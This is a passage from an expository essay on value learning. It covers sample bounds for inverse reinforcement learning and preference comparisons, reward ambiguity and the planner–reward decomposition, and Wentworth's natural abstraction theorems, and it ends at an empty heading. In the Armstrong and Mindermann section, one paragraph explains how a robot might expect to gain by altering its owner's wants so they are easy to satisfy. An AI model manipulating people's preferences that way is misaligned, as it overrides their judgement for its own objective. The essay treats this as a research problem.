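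Syed and Schapire also show that a learner can do without demonstrations if its designers specify which features are good. They gave a simulated car three features, which rewarded speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit things, with 2.23 collisions a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied the collisions. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed and hit nothing, and it drove the same way without the expert. It needed no demonstrations because the designers had supplied the values themselves when they fixed the signs of the features. If the expert did want collisions, the algorithm did not learn what he valued.

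### Comparisons and a real lower bound

Proofs that some number of examples is necessary do exist for learning from comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study models of the Bradley–Terry kind with $d$ known features and $n$ comparisons. They measure error by taking each pair of options that the person compared, squaring the mistake in the predicted reward gap, and averaging over the pairs. Results that they build on establish that the best possible method, facing the reward function that is hardest for it, leaves an error of the order of

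$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

A learner needs about 100 times as many comparisons to keep the error fixed when $d$ rises from 10 to 1,000, and no algorithm can avoid this increase. Zarncke's argument needed a result of this kind. The result also fits the analysis of weights above, because Yao and colleagues limit the squares of the weights, not the sum of their absolute values.

A learner needs many more comparisons than demonstrations because each comparison can carry much less information. The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit, so $n$ answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ possibilities. Just working out whether each of 1,000 weights is positive or negative means distinguishing $2^{1000}$ possibilities, which takes at least 1,000 comparisons however well the learner picks them. A demonstration can carry more because it contains many choices. The simulated driver made 1,200 choices in two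 minutes, each among five actions, which could in principle carry about 2,800 bits. Most consecutive choices were presumably the same, so the true figure must be far lower, but learning 15 weights doesn't take many bits.

The new result in Yao and colleagues' paper concerns the case where $d$ features are available but only $k$ of them affect the person's choices. Someone buying a phone might look at the price, the camera and the interface and ignore the other entries in the specification. The smallest achievable error is then of the order of

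$$\frac{k}{n}\log\frac{d}{k}.$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\ln(d/k)$ is about 46. Ignoring constant factors, which may differ between the two formulas, the learner needs about 22 times fewer comparisons than if all 1,000 might matter, and between four and five times more than if it already knew which 10 to use. Values can therefore be learned from few comparisons even in a mind that represents many features, provided that each judgement depends on only a few of them.

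The method that achieves this exact rate is impractical because it tries every possible set of $k$ features, and there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. A practical substitute adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this comes close to the best rate if the features are not too nearly redundant. Without that condition, they guarantee only an error of order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$, which shrinks much more slowly as the number of comparisons grows.

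They tried the penalty on two sets of human judgements about text. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and trained only a final layer on the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the model computes for each text. The penalty raised the accuracy of the predicted choices by at least three percentage points. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9 points. On the first data set, the penalised layer kept about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) after 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) after 3,200. The second data set gave almost the same percentages. The number of features kept grew with the data, as one would expect if a learner with more evidence can justify using more features. The experiment doesn't show where that growth would stop, so these figures can't be read as measurements of how many features human preferences have.

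### The proposed elbow at 150

Zarncke suggests measuring the dimension directly. Researchers would ask people to compare pairs of options that bear on their values, then plot how well a model predicts further answers against the number of comparisons $N$ it was trained on. If values have about ten dimensions, he expects an elbow in the curve at around 150 comparisons, after which more data helps less.

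The figure is at least possible, since 150 answers can supply up to 15 bits for each of ten weights, though they would not be enough to determine even the signs of a thousand weights. Still, an error that falls as $d/n$ has no natural elbow. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the error, whether from 15 to 30 or from 150 to 300, and where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes. Researchers would learn more from the number of comparisons needed to reach a fixed accuracy, because that number grows with the dimension.

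An early plateau in the learning curve would reflect the dimension of the questions as well as that of the values. Yao and colleagues' lower bound depends on the number of independent directions in which the compared options differ, which can be much smaller than $d$. If every question asks the owner whether she would rather have the mugs or the plates put away first, a model will soon predict her answers almost perfectly. The curve will flatten early, though she may care about many other things. The error measure would not reveal this, because it covers only the pairs she compared. An early plateau would be good evidence for low-dimensional values only if the questions ranged as widely as the values might, and included matters such as what to save from a flood.

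Prior knowledge would also affect the curve. A model that has read a great deal of text can predict that most people would choose not to scald a baby before it has seen a single comparison. Researchers would have to separate what the model already knew about values from what it learned through the comparisons. The distinction hardly matters to a robot's owner, who benefits either way, but with this prior knowledge an early plateau would reflect the model's training more than the complexity of what she wants.

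### When the features are wrong

Every bound so far assumes that the learner has the right features. Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for some error here, and it shows how little. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the true reward and the best weighted sum of the available features. The theorem then requires

$$\varepsilon' \le \frac{1}{3}\left(\varepsilon - \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

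again leaving out errors in the other calculations. With the tolerance at 10% of the greatest possible total, the right-hand side reaches zero when $\varepsilon_R = 0.05$. Suppose the owner gives a reward of $-0.1$ to any state in which the cat has nowhere to sleep, and none of the robot's features, alone or in combination, tracks that. The guarantee then fails for every value of $m$. The robot could watch her for 52 years and still have no promise of coming within 10%.

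The designer could avoid choosing features by giving every state its own feature, which Abbeel and Ng observe allows any reward function to be expressed. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a learner of this kind, which has to recover a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal. The number of samples they prove sufficient grows with the square of the number of states, and a kitchen with twenty objects that can each be in ten places has $10^{20}$ states. Their bound also rises as the expert's policy becomes harder to distinguish from the alternatives. If that policy only ties with others for optimal, the learner would need infinitely many samples, because the slightest error in estimating how the environment works can change the answer.

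Learning values thus depends mostly on having good features. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much it helps if those features resemble a person's own. They used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness, loyalty and enjoyability, with 20 people for each quality. The researchers averaged the answers.

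They then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models and gave each set of scores to a simple learner. The learner predicts the rating of a new action from the ratings of those it has tried,

$$\hat y = K_*^\top K^{-1} y,$$

where $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ holds the similarities among the actions it has tried, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new one. A learner that loses points for stealing sweets will avoid stealing money if its similarity scores put the two close together. It had 1,000 turns, choosing each time from ten actions drawn from a set of 25, and then faced the other 25 with no further feedback. The feedback differed from the average human rating by only about one point in a typical turn, so a single try revealed almost everything about an action. In effect the learner had to generalise from 25 labelled examples.

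Learners whose similarity scores agreed better with people's chose better among the unfamiliar actions. Across the models, the rank correlation between agreement and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. All four correlations were higher when Wynn and colleagues counted only similarities between familiar and unfamiliar actions, reaching 0.77 for morality. They had predicted from their theoretical analysis that those similarities would matter most. Closer agreement improved choices among unfamiliar actions for all ten qualities except how difficult an action is. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person for a shared set of similarities to help.

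Two further tests count against the possibility that the correlation across models arises because the models that agree best with people are also better in other ways. When the researchers gradually moved each model's similarity scores towards the human ones, performance improved for every model. In the second test, on unfamiliar actions, the learner picked an action rated below 50 for morality about 18 times in 1,000 turns with human similarities, compared with 438 times with similarities based on the number of characters in each description. When the reward was instead the length of the description, the character counts helped on familiar actions, but the human similarities did slightly better on unfamiliar ones. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the character counts being very sensitive to how the actions were split.

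In simulations with artificial ratings, the researchers varied the agreement and measured how long learning took. Learners with better agreement tended to settle on the best action in fewer turns, with correlations between $-0.61$ and $-0.74$ for three kinds of learner. Below a certain level of agreement, learners that used the similarities did worse than a standard method that treated every action as unrelated to the others. A robot with badly wrong concepts may therefore learn its owner's values more slowly than a robot with no concepts, because it applies each lesson to the wrong things.

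The evidence is strong, but only for a narrow claim. All 50 actions came from a single category of one data set, covering what people justly deserve, and all the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. When the researchers asked nine chat models to play the same game directly, most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, so differences in similarity could have little effect. The correlation with average rating fell to 0.1.

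### Learning one person after many others

Averaging over 20 raters also removes what a household robot most needs to learn, which is how its owner differs from other people. A low-rank model of rewards tries to recover this cheaply. It applies the factors of variation from population surveys to the weights themselves, and writes person $i$'s weights as

$$w_i = \bar w + z_{i1}u_1 + \dots + z_{im}u_m,$$

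where $\bar w$ is the average person's list of weights, and the patterns $u_j$ and scores $z_{ij}$ work as they do for survey answers. Separate weights on 1,000 features for 10,000 people would come to 10 million numbers. With five patterns, the model has 6,000 numbers for the average and the patterns and 50,000 for the individual scores.

The saving is greatest for a newcomer. If she compares options $A$ and $B$, and $\Delta$ is the difference between their features, the reward gap is

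$$w_i^\top\Delta = \bar w^\top\Delta + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{ij}\,(u_j^\top\Delta).$$

The robot knows the first term before she says anything, and it can compute each $u_j^\top\Delta$. It therefore has five known features and only needs to learn their five weights. This reduces the problem from $d = 1{,}000$ to $d = 5$, so by the $d/n$ rule the robot needs about 200 times fewer comparisons. Decomposed reward models, which Zarncke cites in support of low-dimensional values, also express different people's preferences through a common set of directions.

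The five patterns themselves had to be learned from questions that thousands of other people answered earlier. They also miss whatever is peculiar to her, such as her attachment to the teapot. More answers from her won't fix this, because they only make the robot's estimate of her five scores more precise. A designer can add a personal remainder to her weights so that the robot can learn about the teapot, but the remainder has 1,000 entries. The robot then has to assume that most of them are zero or ask her many more questions.

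## Why behaviour does not settle values, and what looking inside adds

More data makes a learner's estimates more precise, but it cannot distinguish between two sets of values that lead to exactly the same behaviour. A robot that had watched its owner in every possible situation would still have to choose between them. The choice matters as soon as the robot does something she wouldn't have done herself.

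### Many rewards for one policy

In the paper that introduced IRL, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Let $a_1$ stand for whatever action the policy takes in each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$. As The Gradient explains, the policy is optimal exactly when

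$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

for every other action $a$, where $R$ lists the reward in each state. The part $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward that the owner can expect from each state if she carries on as usual. The condition therefore requires that departing from her habits for one step never leads, on average, to a better state.

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, makes the left-hand side zero and so meets this condition. There are also many less trivial solutions, because doubling a solution or adding two of them gives another. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed picking the reward function that puts the widest gap between the policy's action and the next best, with a penalty that pushes most rewards to zero. These are sensible tie-breakers, but nothing in the owner's behaviour shows that she cares about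 only a few states.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that leave the data the same. One of them, potential shaping, attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds a bonus to each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole history the bonuses cancel, apart from the starting term:

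$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Discounting aside, a reward function could add ten points whenever a mug enters the cupboard and subtract ten whenever it leaves, and it would fit the owner's behaviour as well as one without those adjustments. All courses of action from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

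An expert who makes random errors reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. If the probability of each action rises with its long-term value, much as in the Bradley–Terry model, a reward of zero everywhere would produce purely random behaviour, so an expert who consistently favours one action cannot have that reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, in this case, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and no further if the learner knows how the environment works and how the expert discounts the future.

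Skalse and colleagues consider the remaining ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer in the intended use. Potential shaping is harmless for choosing actions. Other changes are harmless only while the world stays as it is. Suppose a cup on a narrow shelf falls half the time. One reward function gives 1 when the cup stays and $-1$ when it falls, and another gives the reverse. Under both, putting a cup there is worth 0 on average, so the owner's behaviour doesn't show which one she has. Once she fits a rail that stops cups from falling, putting a cup there is worth 1 under the first and $-1$ under the second.

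Watching her in both kitchens would resolve this. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea to a learner that moves first and varies its own policy to put the other agent in different situations. Economists who infer preferences from choices over time have the same difficulty (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They want the preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and has varied little, so past sales alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Both fields assume that people act to maximise an expected reward, and the ambiguity gets much worse without that assumption.

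### A planner and a reward

People fall short of their own aims in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore split behaviour into two unknowns. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. An observer sees only the result,

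$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$.

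That planner, paired with a reward of zero, describes a person with no preferences. Two more pairs are just as easy to construct. In one, the person is fully rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. In the other, she is fully anti-rational, always picking the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is $-1$ for whatever she does. More generally, reversing both the sign of any reward and the planner's response to it leaves behaviour unchanged.

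Suppose the owner washes her breakfast mug at once but leaves her supper mug in the sink overnight. If we treat these as two separate choices, at least five interpretations fit them.

| Reading | Supper mug: reward for washing, leaving | Breakfast mug: reward for washing, leaving | How she chooses | What a robot maximising the reward would wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both clean, but is tired after supper | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward at breakfast, lowest at supper | Both |
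| Fully rational | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Always the highest | Breakfast mug only |
| Fully anti-rational | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Always the lowest | Supper mug only |
| No preferences | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Same actions whatever the reward | Anything |
| Wants both dirty | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward at breakfast, highest at supper | Neither |

The readings make the same predictions about everything she will ever do with the mugs. Yet each of a robot's four options could be justified by one reading and is the worst possible under another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result, that whatever a system does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

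Modelling people's errors as random doesn't help here. The owner's lapse happens every night, so a learner that assumed random errors would conclude that she likes the supper mug dirty. Even if she complains in the morning that she should have washed it, that doesn't establish the first reading, because what she says is also part of her policy. A planner that produces the dirty mug can also produce insincere or mistaken remarks.

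Paul Christiano, who also led the work on comparing video clips, reached a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He gives the learner unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this problem is wide open. A robot that only imitates her doesn't need to solve it, but will leave the supper mug in the sink, as she does. To do better than she does, the robot must know which parts of her behaviour to discard, and it can't learn this by predicting her behaviour more accurately. Christiano expects that fully describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be at least as hard as fully modelling human behaviour. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely reproductive success.

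Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in such a domain. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Christiano thinks designing a city is probably beyond this approach.

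### Why simplicity does not pick the intended reading

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out both the planner and the reward. Take any pair that fits the owner's behaviour. A few extra lines of code can run its planner on its reward, which gives $\pi$, and then present $\pi$ as a planner that ignores its input, next to a reward of zero. Writing $p_\pi$ for that planner and $K$ for program length,

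$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits, where $c$ is the length of the extra lines. The same reasoning covers the fully rational and fully anti-rational pairs, so all three are close to the shortest possible. Reversing two signs also takes only a few lines, which means that a reading and its opposite have nearly the same length.

Counting the program's running time as well as its length still does not identify the intended reading. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, but using one degenerate pair in some situations and a different one in the rest could meet that requirement.

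The inequality leaves open whether the intended pair is just as short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, because it has to state how far the person falls short in each situation, whereas in the three degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias.

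A critic on LessWrong objected that the intended pair, even if complicated, may still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. In that case the shortest program for each degenerate pair would contain the intended pair, because it has to produce $\pi$. The critic added that the same argument would apply to physics, where one could claim that the universe began as an empty void under a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is a poor guide to physical law. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, and that the equivalent for a person is predicting $\pi$, which simplicity does help with.

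The critic is right that the conjecture lacks a proof, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it. A physical theory with two sign errors that cancel out still makes correct predictions, because physicists use the whole theory. A value learner keeps the reward and discards the planner, so the error in the reward is no longer cancelled. A strict preference for short programs might decide between the correct and reversed versions, since in the usual scheme each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability. However, which version is shorter can depend on the programming language, and a designer can't learn which language to use by watching the owner.

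The choice of reading also determines what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement leads the owner to buy a plastic tea set, she may be a rational person who now wants plastic, or her wants may be the same as before and the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot that gives even a small probability to the first reading may expect to gain by changing her, because it can give her wants that are very easy to satisfy.

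### Knowing every weight

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate what access to a person's internals could add. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, though he is playing as confidently as if he did. Alice calls rather than folding. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, and the difference would show in Alice's program. If she wants money, the program computes a variable called P_win from her cards and calls when it is above 0.5; if she wants to flatter Bob, it computes P_win from his behaviour and calls when it is below 0.5.

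This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. If P_win in the first program is really Alice's estimate of her chance of losing, then she calls when she expects to lose, so she must want Bob to have the money, even though the program is unchanged. The variable rises when her cards are good, but that shows it stands for winning only if her beliefs are mostly accurate. That is a safe assumption about a competent poker player, but it is an assumption about her rationality that the program alone doesn't establish. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) analyses the corresponding problem for an observer who sees only behaviour, which doesn't fully determine either an agent's model of the world or its rewards.

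Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent would do in any circumstances. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour, which for a neural network means every weight and connection. This is like having a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that show which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions.

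Inferring an algorithm from behaviour takes assumptions, and so does inferring preferences from the algorithm, even with complete knowledge of the starting point. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, since a program can always do extra calculations and discard the results. Armstrong thinks simplicity is an effective guide for choosing among these algorithms, but not for choosing among the many ways to label an algorithm's parts. An observer could label almost an entire network "action selector" and reduce its beliefs and preferences to wires that pass signals along. This labelling still reproduces the person's behaviour but gives them no preferences. It is also simpler than a sensible labelling, because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

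There may also be no part of the algorithm that corresponds to preferences. A commenter suggested to Armstrong that observers might calculate preferences from many parts of a system that never calculates them itself. Armstrong agreed that ascribing preferences is a way of interpreting an agent, and he has compared it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

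Dennett's observer wants to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong wants to find preferences so that someone can satisfy them. Armstrong doesn't regard the division into planner and reward as a natural fact about the world. He can't choose a division by predictive success, because all five readings of the mugs predict equally well. The intentional stance rules out the anti-rational reading only by assuming rationality from the start. An observer using the simplest form of the stance would also conclude that the owner wants her supper mug dirty.

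### What narrows the choice

White-box access excludes many readings if each reading makes a claim about mechanism as well as behaviour. If the owner had no preferences, no signal in her brain should both track how clean the mugs are and alter her choices when someone changes the signal. Reliably measuring such a signal would exclude that reading. If the signal were as strong after supper as at breakfast, and tiredness blocked the step from signal to action, the evidence would favour the reading that she wants both mugs clean. It would not exclude the reading that she wants both dirty, because the same circuits fit that reading if a high signal means "bad". Ruling it out requires a rule about what the signal means, such as that people generally pursue what they want.

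Armstrong and Mindermann call such a rule a normative assumption, and they hope that a few will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. Armstrong has since proposed several, including that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that personal crises accompany sudden changes of preference. A learner could apply the first by measuring how quickly each part of a system responds to new observations, which requires no knowledge of human life, but to apply the second it would have to know what a crisis is. Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would eliminate the three degenerate pairs. He expects others almost as bad to replace them, so that a designer who kept eliminating them would end up specifying the intended pair by hand.

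Existing methods mostly put their assumptions into the planner. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person who alternates between planning and acting, so that a failed attempt can still be evidence of a goal. Someone who climbs on a chair and still can't reach the top shelf presumably wants something from it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, warn that a poor model of how people form preferences can lead to poor estimates of their rewards. They tested whether researchers can instead influence people to express their preferences as the model assumes.

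Another proposal is to compare what people do with what they approve of, because many biases affect the two differently. The owner leaves her supper mug in the sink but is pleased to find that the robot has washed it. Giving more weight to her approval is a normative assumption, though most people would make it without hesitation. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* outlines Armstrong's own agenda, which starts from people's judgements that one thing is better than another. The agenda pairs each judgement with the mental model the person was using at the time, and tries to combine them into a single utility function.

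The theorem also applies to people inferring one another's values. Since people often agree about these values, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The agreement has limits. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In research on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles that tests the standard theory of rational choice, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

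Prediction alone is enough for some purposes. A robot that only has to perform as well as its owner can rely on the apprenticeship guarantee, which holds even if the robot never recovers her reward. The robot can also learn to predict what people would say about her motives, for example that most of them would blame the supper mug on tiredness. Treating those verdicts as the truth about her is still a decision its designers have to make. Finding her values inside a model, and using them to improve on what she does, also requires shared concepts. Unless the model has something close to the human ideas of wanting, believing and making a mistake, nobody will know which of its parts to call her values.

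One of Armstrong's commenters thinks that capable systems will have these ideas because they make the world easier to describe. For example, ice hockey teams switch ends at the start of the second period. An observer who had recorded only where each player tends to skate would have to start again, but one who knew which goal each team wanted to score in would only have to update one fact. The commenter takes an abstraction's usefulness to humans as evidence that an AI will find it useful too. Armstrong replied that some divisions are easy for people because they already have a theory of mind, but may not be simple for an agent without one. He thinks the disagreement is worth investigating empirically.

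## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its theorems

Armstrong's commenter expected capable systems to share ideas such as wanting and believing. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction about most human concepts, and he divides it into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that the information about a chunk of the world that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the chunk itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide range of minds and learning systems arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth notes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like abstractability has to be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

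The mathematics mostly concerns abstractability and convergence, since human-compatibility depends on facts about people. Babies, for instance, learn a new word from a handful of examples. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer from this that a child must do nearly all the narrowing down of possible meanings before hearing the word.

### What survives at a distance

A litre of air in a sealed, insulated jar contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules. It takes six numbers to give each molecule's position and velocity, so a full description takes about $1.5\times10^{23}$ numbers. Even someone who knew them all to many decimal places could follow the molecules only briefly, because each collision magnifies earlier errors. Only the quantities that collisions cannot change remain predictable. The number of molecules and their total energy stay the same, and the jar fixes the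 volume. Those three numbers determine the temperature and pressure, which are all that someone across the room needs to predict whether the lid will pop off.

The Telephone theorem, an early result of Wentworth's, describes how information fades in this way. Its name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. The theorem assumes a Markov chain,

$$X_0 \to X_1 \to X_2 \to \cdots,$$

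in which each variable influences the later ones only through the next in line. For the jar, $X_0$ could be the state of the gas and each later $X_t$ the state of a larger shell around it, provided that any influence has to cross every shell on its way out. The theorem then establishes that there are summaries $f_t(X_t)$ such that

$$P(X_0 \mid X_t) = P(X_0 \mid f_t(X_t)) \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad f_t(X_t) \to f_\infty \;\text{ in probability}.$$

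The equation means that each summary keeps all the information its shell contains about the gas. The limit means that the summaries eventually stop changing from one shell to the next.

The proof tracks the mutual information $I(X_0;X_t)$, the number of bits that $X_t$ reveals about $X_0$. Mutual information can't rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it has to level off. Because of the chain structure, the loss between step $t$ and step $t+k$ is

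$$I(X_0;X_t) - I(X_0;X_{t+k}) = I(X_0;X_t \mid X_{t+k}),$$

and once the loss is close to zero, an observer of the later variable holds almost the same beliefs about $X_0$ as an observer of the earlier one. Suppose a whispered message consists of two bits. Each player mishears the first bit 10% of the time and never mishears the second. After 20 players the first bit is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than a guess, while the second is intact. In the limit, information about the source is either lost or copied perfectly.

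The theorem puts no limit on how much information gets copied. A chain of perfect photocopiers would pass on a million-bit message intact, so $f_\infty$ would contain a million bits.

### Starting from a short summary

Wentworth's generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem (gKPD) assumes that a short summary exists and derives the form that the probabilities must take. The original theorem, from the 1930s, is about independent measurements of the same kind. If a summary of fixed size captures everything they reveal about some unknown $\Theta$, however many there are, then under mild conditions their distribution belongs to the exponential family. This means that $\Theta$ interacts with the data only through a fixed number of sums.

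The generalised version allows the $n$ measurements to differ in kind and to depend on one another, as long as the dependence is sparse. It assumes that the distribution is a product of factors,

$$P(X \mid \Theta) = \prod_{i \in I} \psi_i(X_{N_i} \mid \Theta),$$

where each factor involves only a small group $N_i$ of the variables. It also assumes a summary $G(X)$ of $D$ numbers, with $D$ much smaller than $n$, for which $P(\Theta \mid X) = P(\Theta \mid G(X))$. Then, for a small set $E$ of exceptional factors,

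$$P(X \mid \Theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\, \exp\Big(U(\Theta)^\top \sum_{i \notin E} g_i(X_{N_i})\Big)\, h(X) \prod_{i \in E} \psi_i(X_{N_i} \mid \Theta).$$

Here $U(\Theta)$ and each $g_i$ are lists of $D$ numbers, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $h$ does not depend on $\Theta$. The velocities in the jar fit this form without exceptions. At temperature $T$ their joint density is proportional to $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{k_BT}\sum_i \tfrac12 m v_i^2\big)$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $m$ is the mass of a molecule. Each $g_i$ is one molecule's kinetic energy, so estimating the temperature from the velocities requires only the total kinetic energy.

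Neither theorem shows that the world has low-dimensional summaries. The gKPD theorem assumes that a low-dimensional summary exists, and the Telephone theorem allows summaries of any size. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made this criticism in 2023, after writing out formal proofs of both theorems. Wentworth had described the low-dimensional claim as more or less proven. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought there was good evidence for the claim from intuition and examples, but advised against counting the theorems as support.

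Wentworth conceded the point, saying he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints, such as the perfectly copied information in the Telephone theorem, as though they implied low dimension in practice. He now thought this was arguably false in general. He had also hoped to use gKPD to show that information stored redundantly across a system must take the exponential form. He told the three critics that his proof of this claim was wrong and that he gave the claim an 80% chance of being false.

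Their other complaint about the Telephone theorem was that it covers only the infinite limit. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise drowns out that information long before it reaches another galaxy. Most useful concepts are like this, so the limit may leave out the summaries people care about. Wentworth agreed, and later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

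### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents replaces the infinite chain with a finite number of pieces of the world, often just two. Call them $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between the two pieces if they are independent once its value is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

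A latent is redundant if each piece is enough to work it out alone:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. A thermometer in either region gives the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

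Either condition is easy to satisfy without the other. $X_1$ mediates between itself and $X_2$, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn more about it from $X_2$. A constant is redundant, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it. The two conditions are useful together because of a theorem that if $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Given the value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both are equal to $\Lambda'$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

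A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it and contains at least as much information. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. The temperature together with the colour of the jar's lid would still mediate between the two regions, but the colour is unnecessary. Whether the gas is warmer than 20°C is redundant but leaves out part of what the regions share. If two variables are both natural latents for the same pieces, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

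Many pairs of variables have no exact natural latent. Suppose the owner and her flatmate each judge whether a plate is clean, each says yes half the time, and they disagree about one plate in ten, unpredictably. Only a constant can be worked out with certainty from each verdict separately, so only a constant is redundant. But a constant doesn't make the verdicts independent, because they still share 0.53 bits of information. An exact natural latent exists only when the variables have some quantity exactly in common and are independent once it is known, so most of the interesting cases are approximate.

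### Translating between two agents

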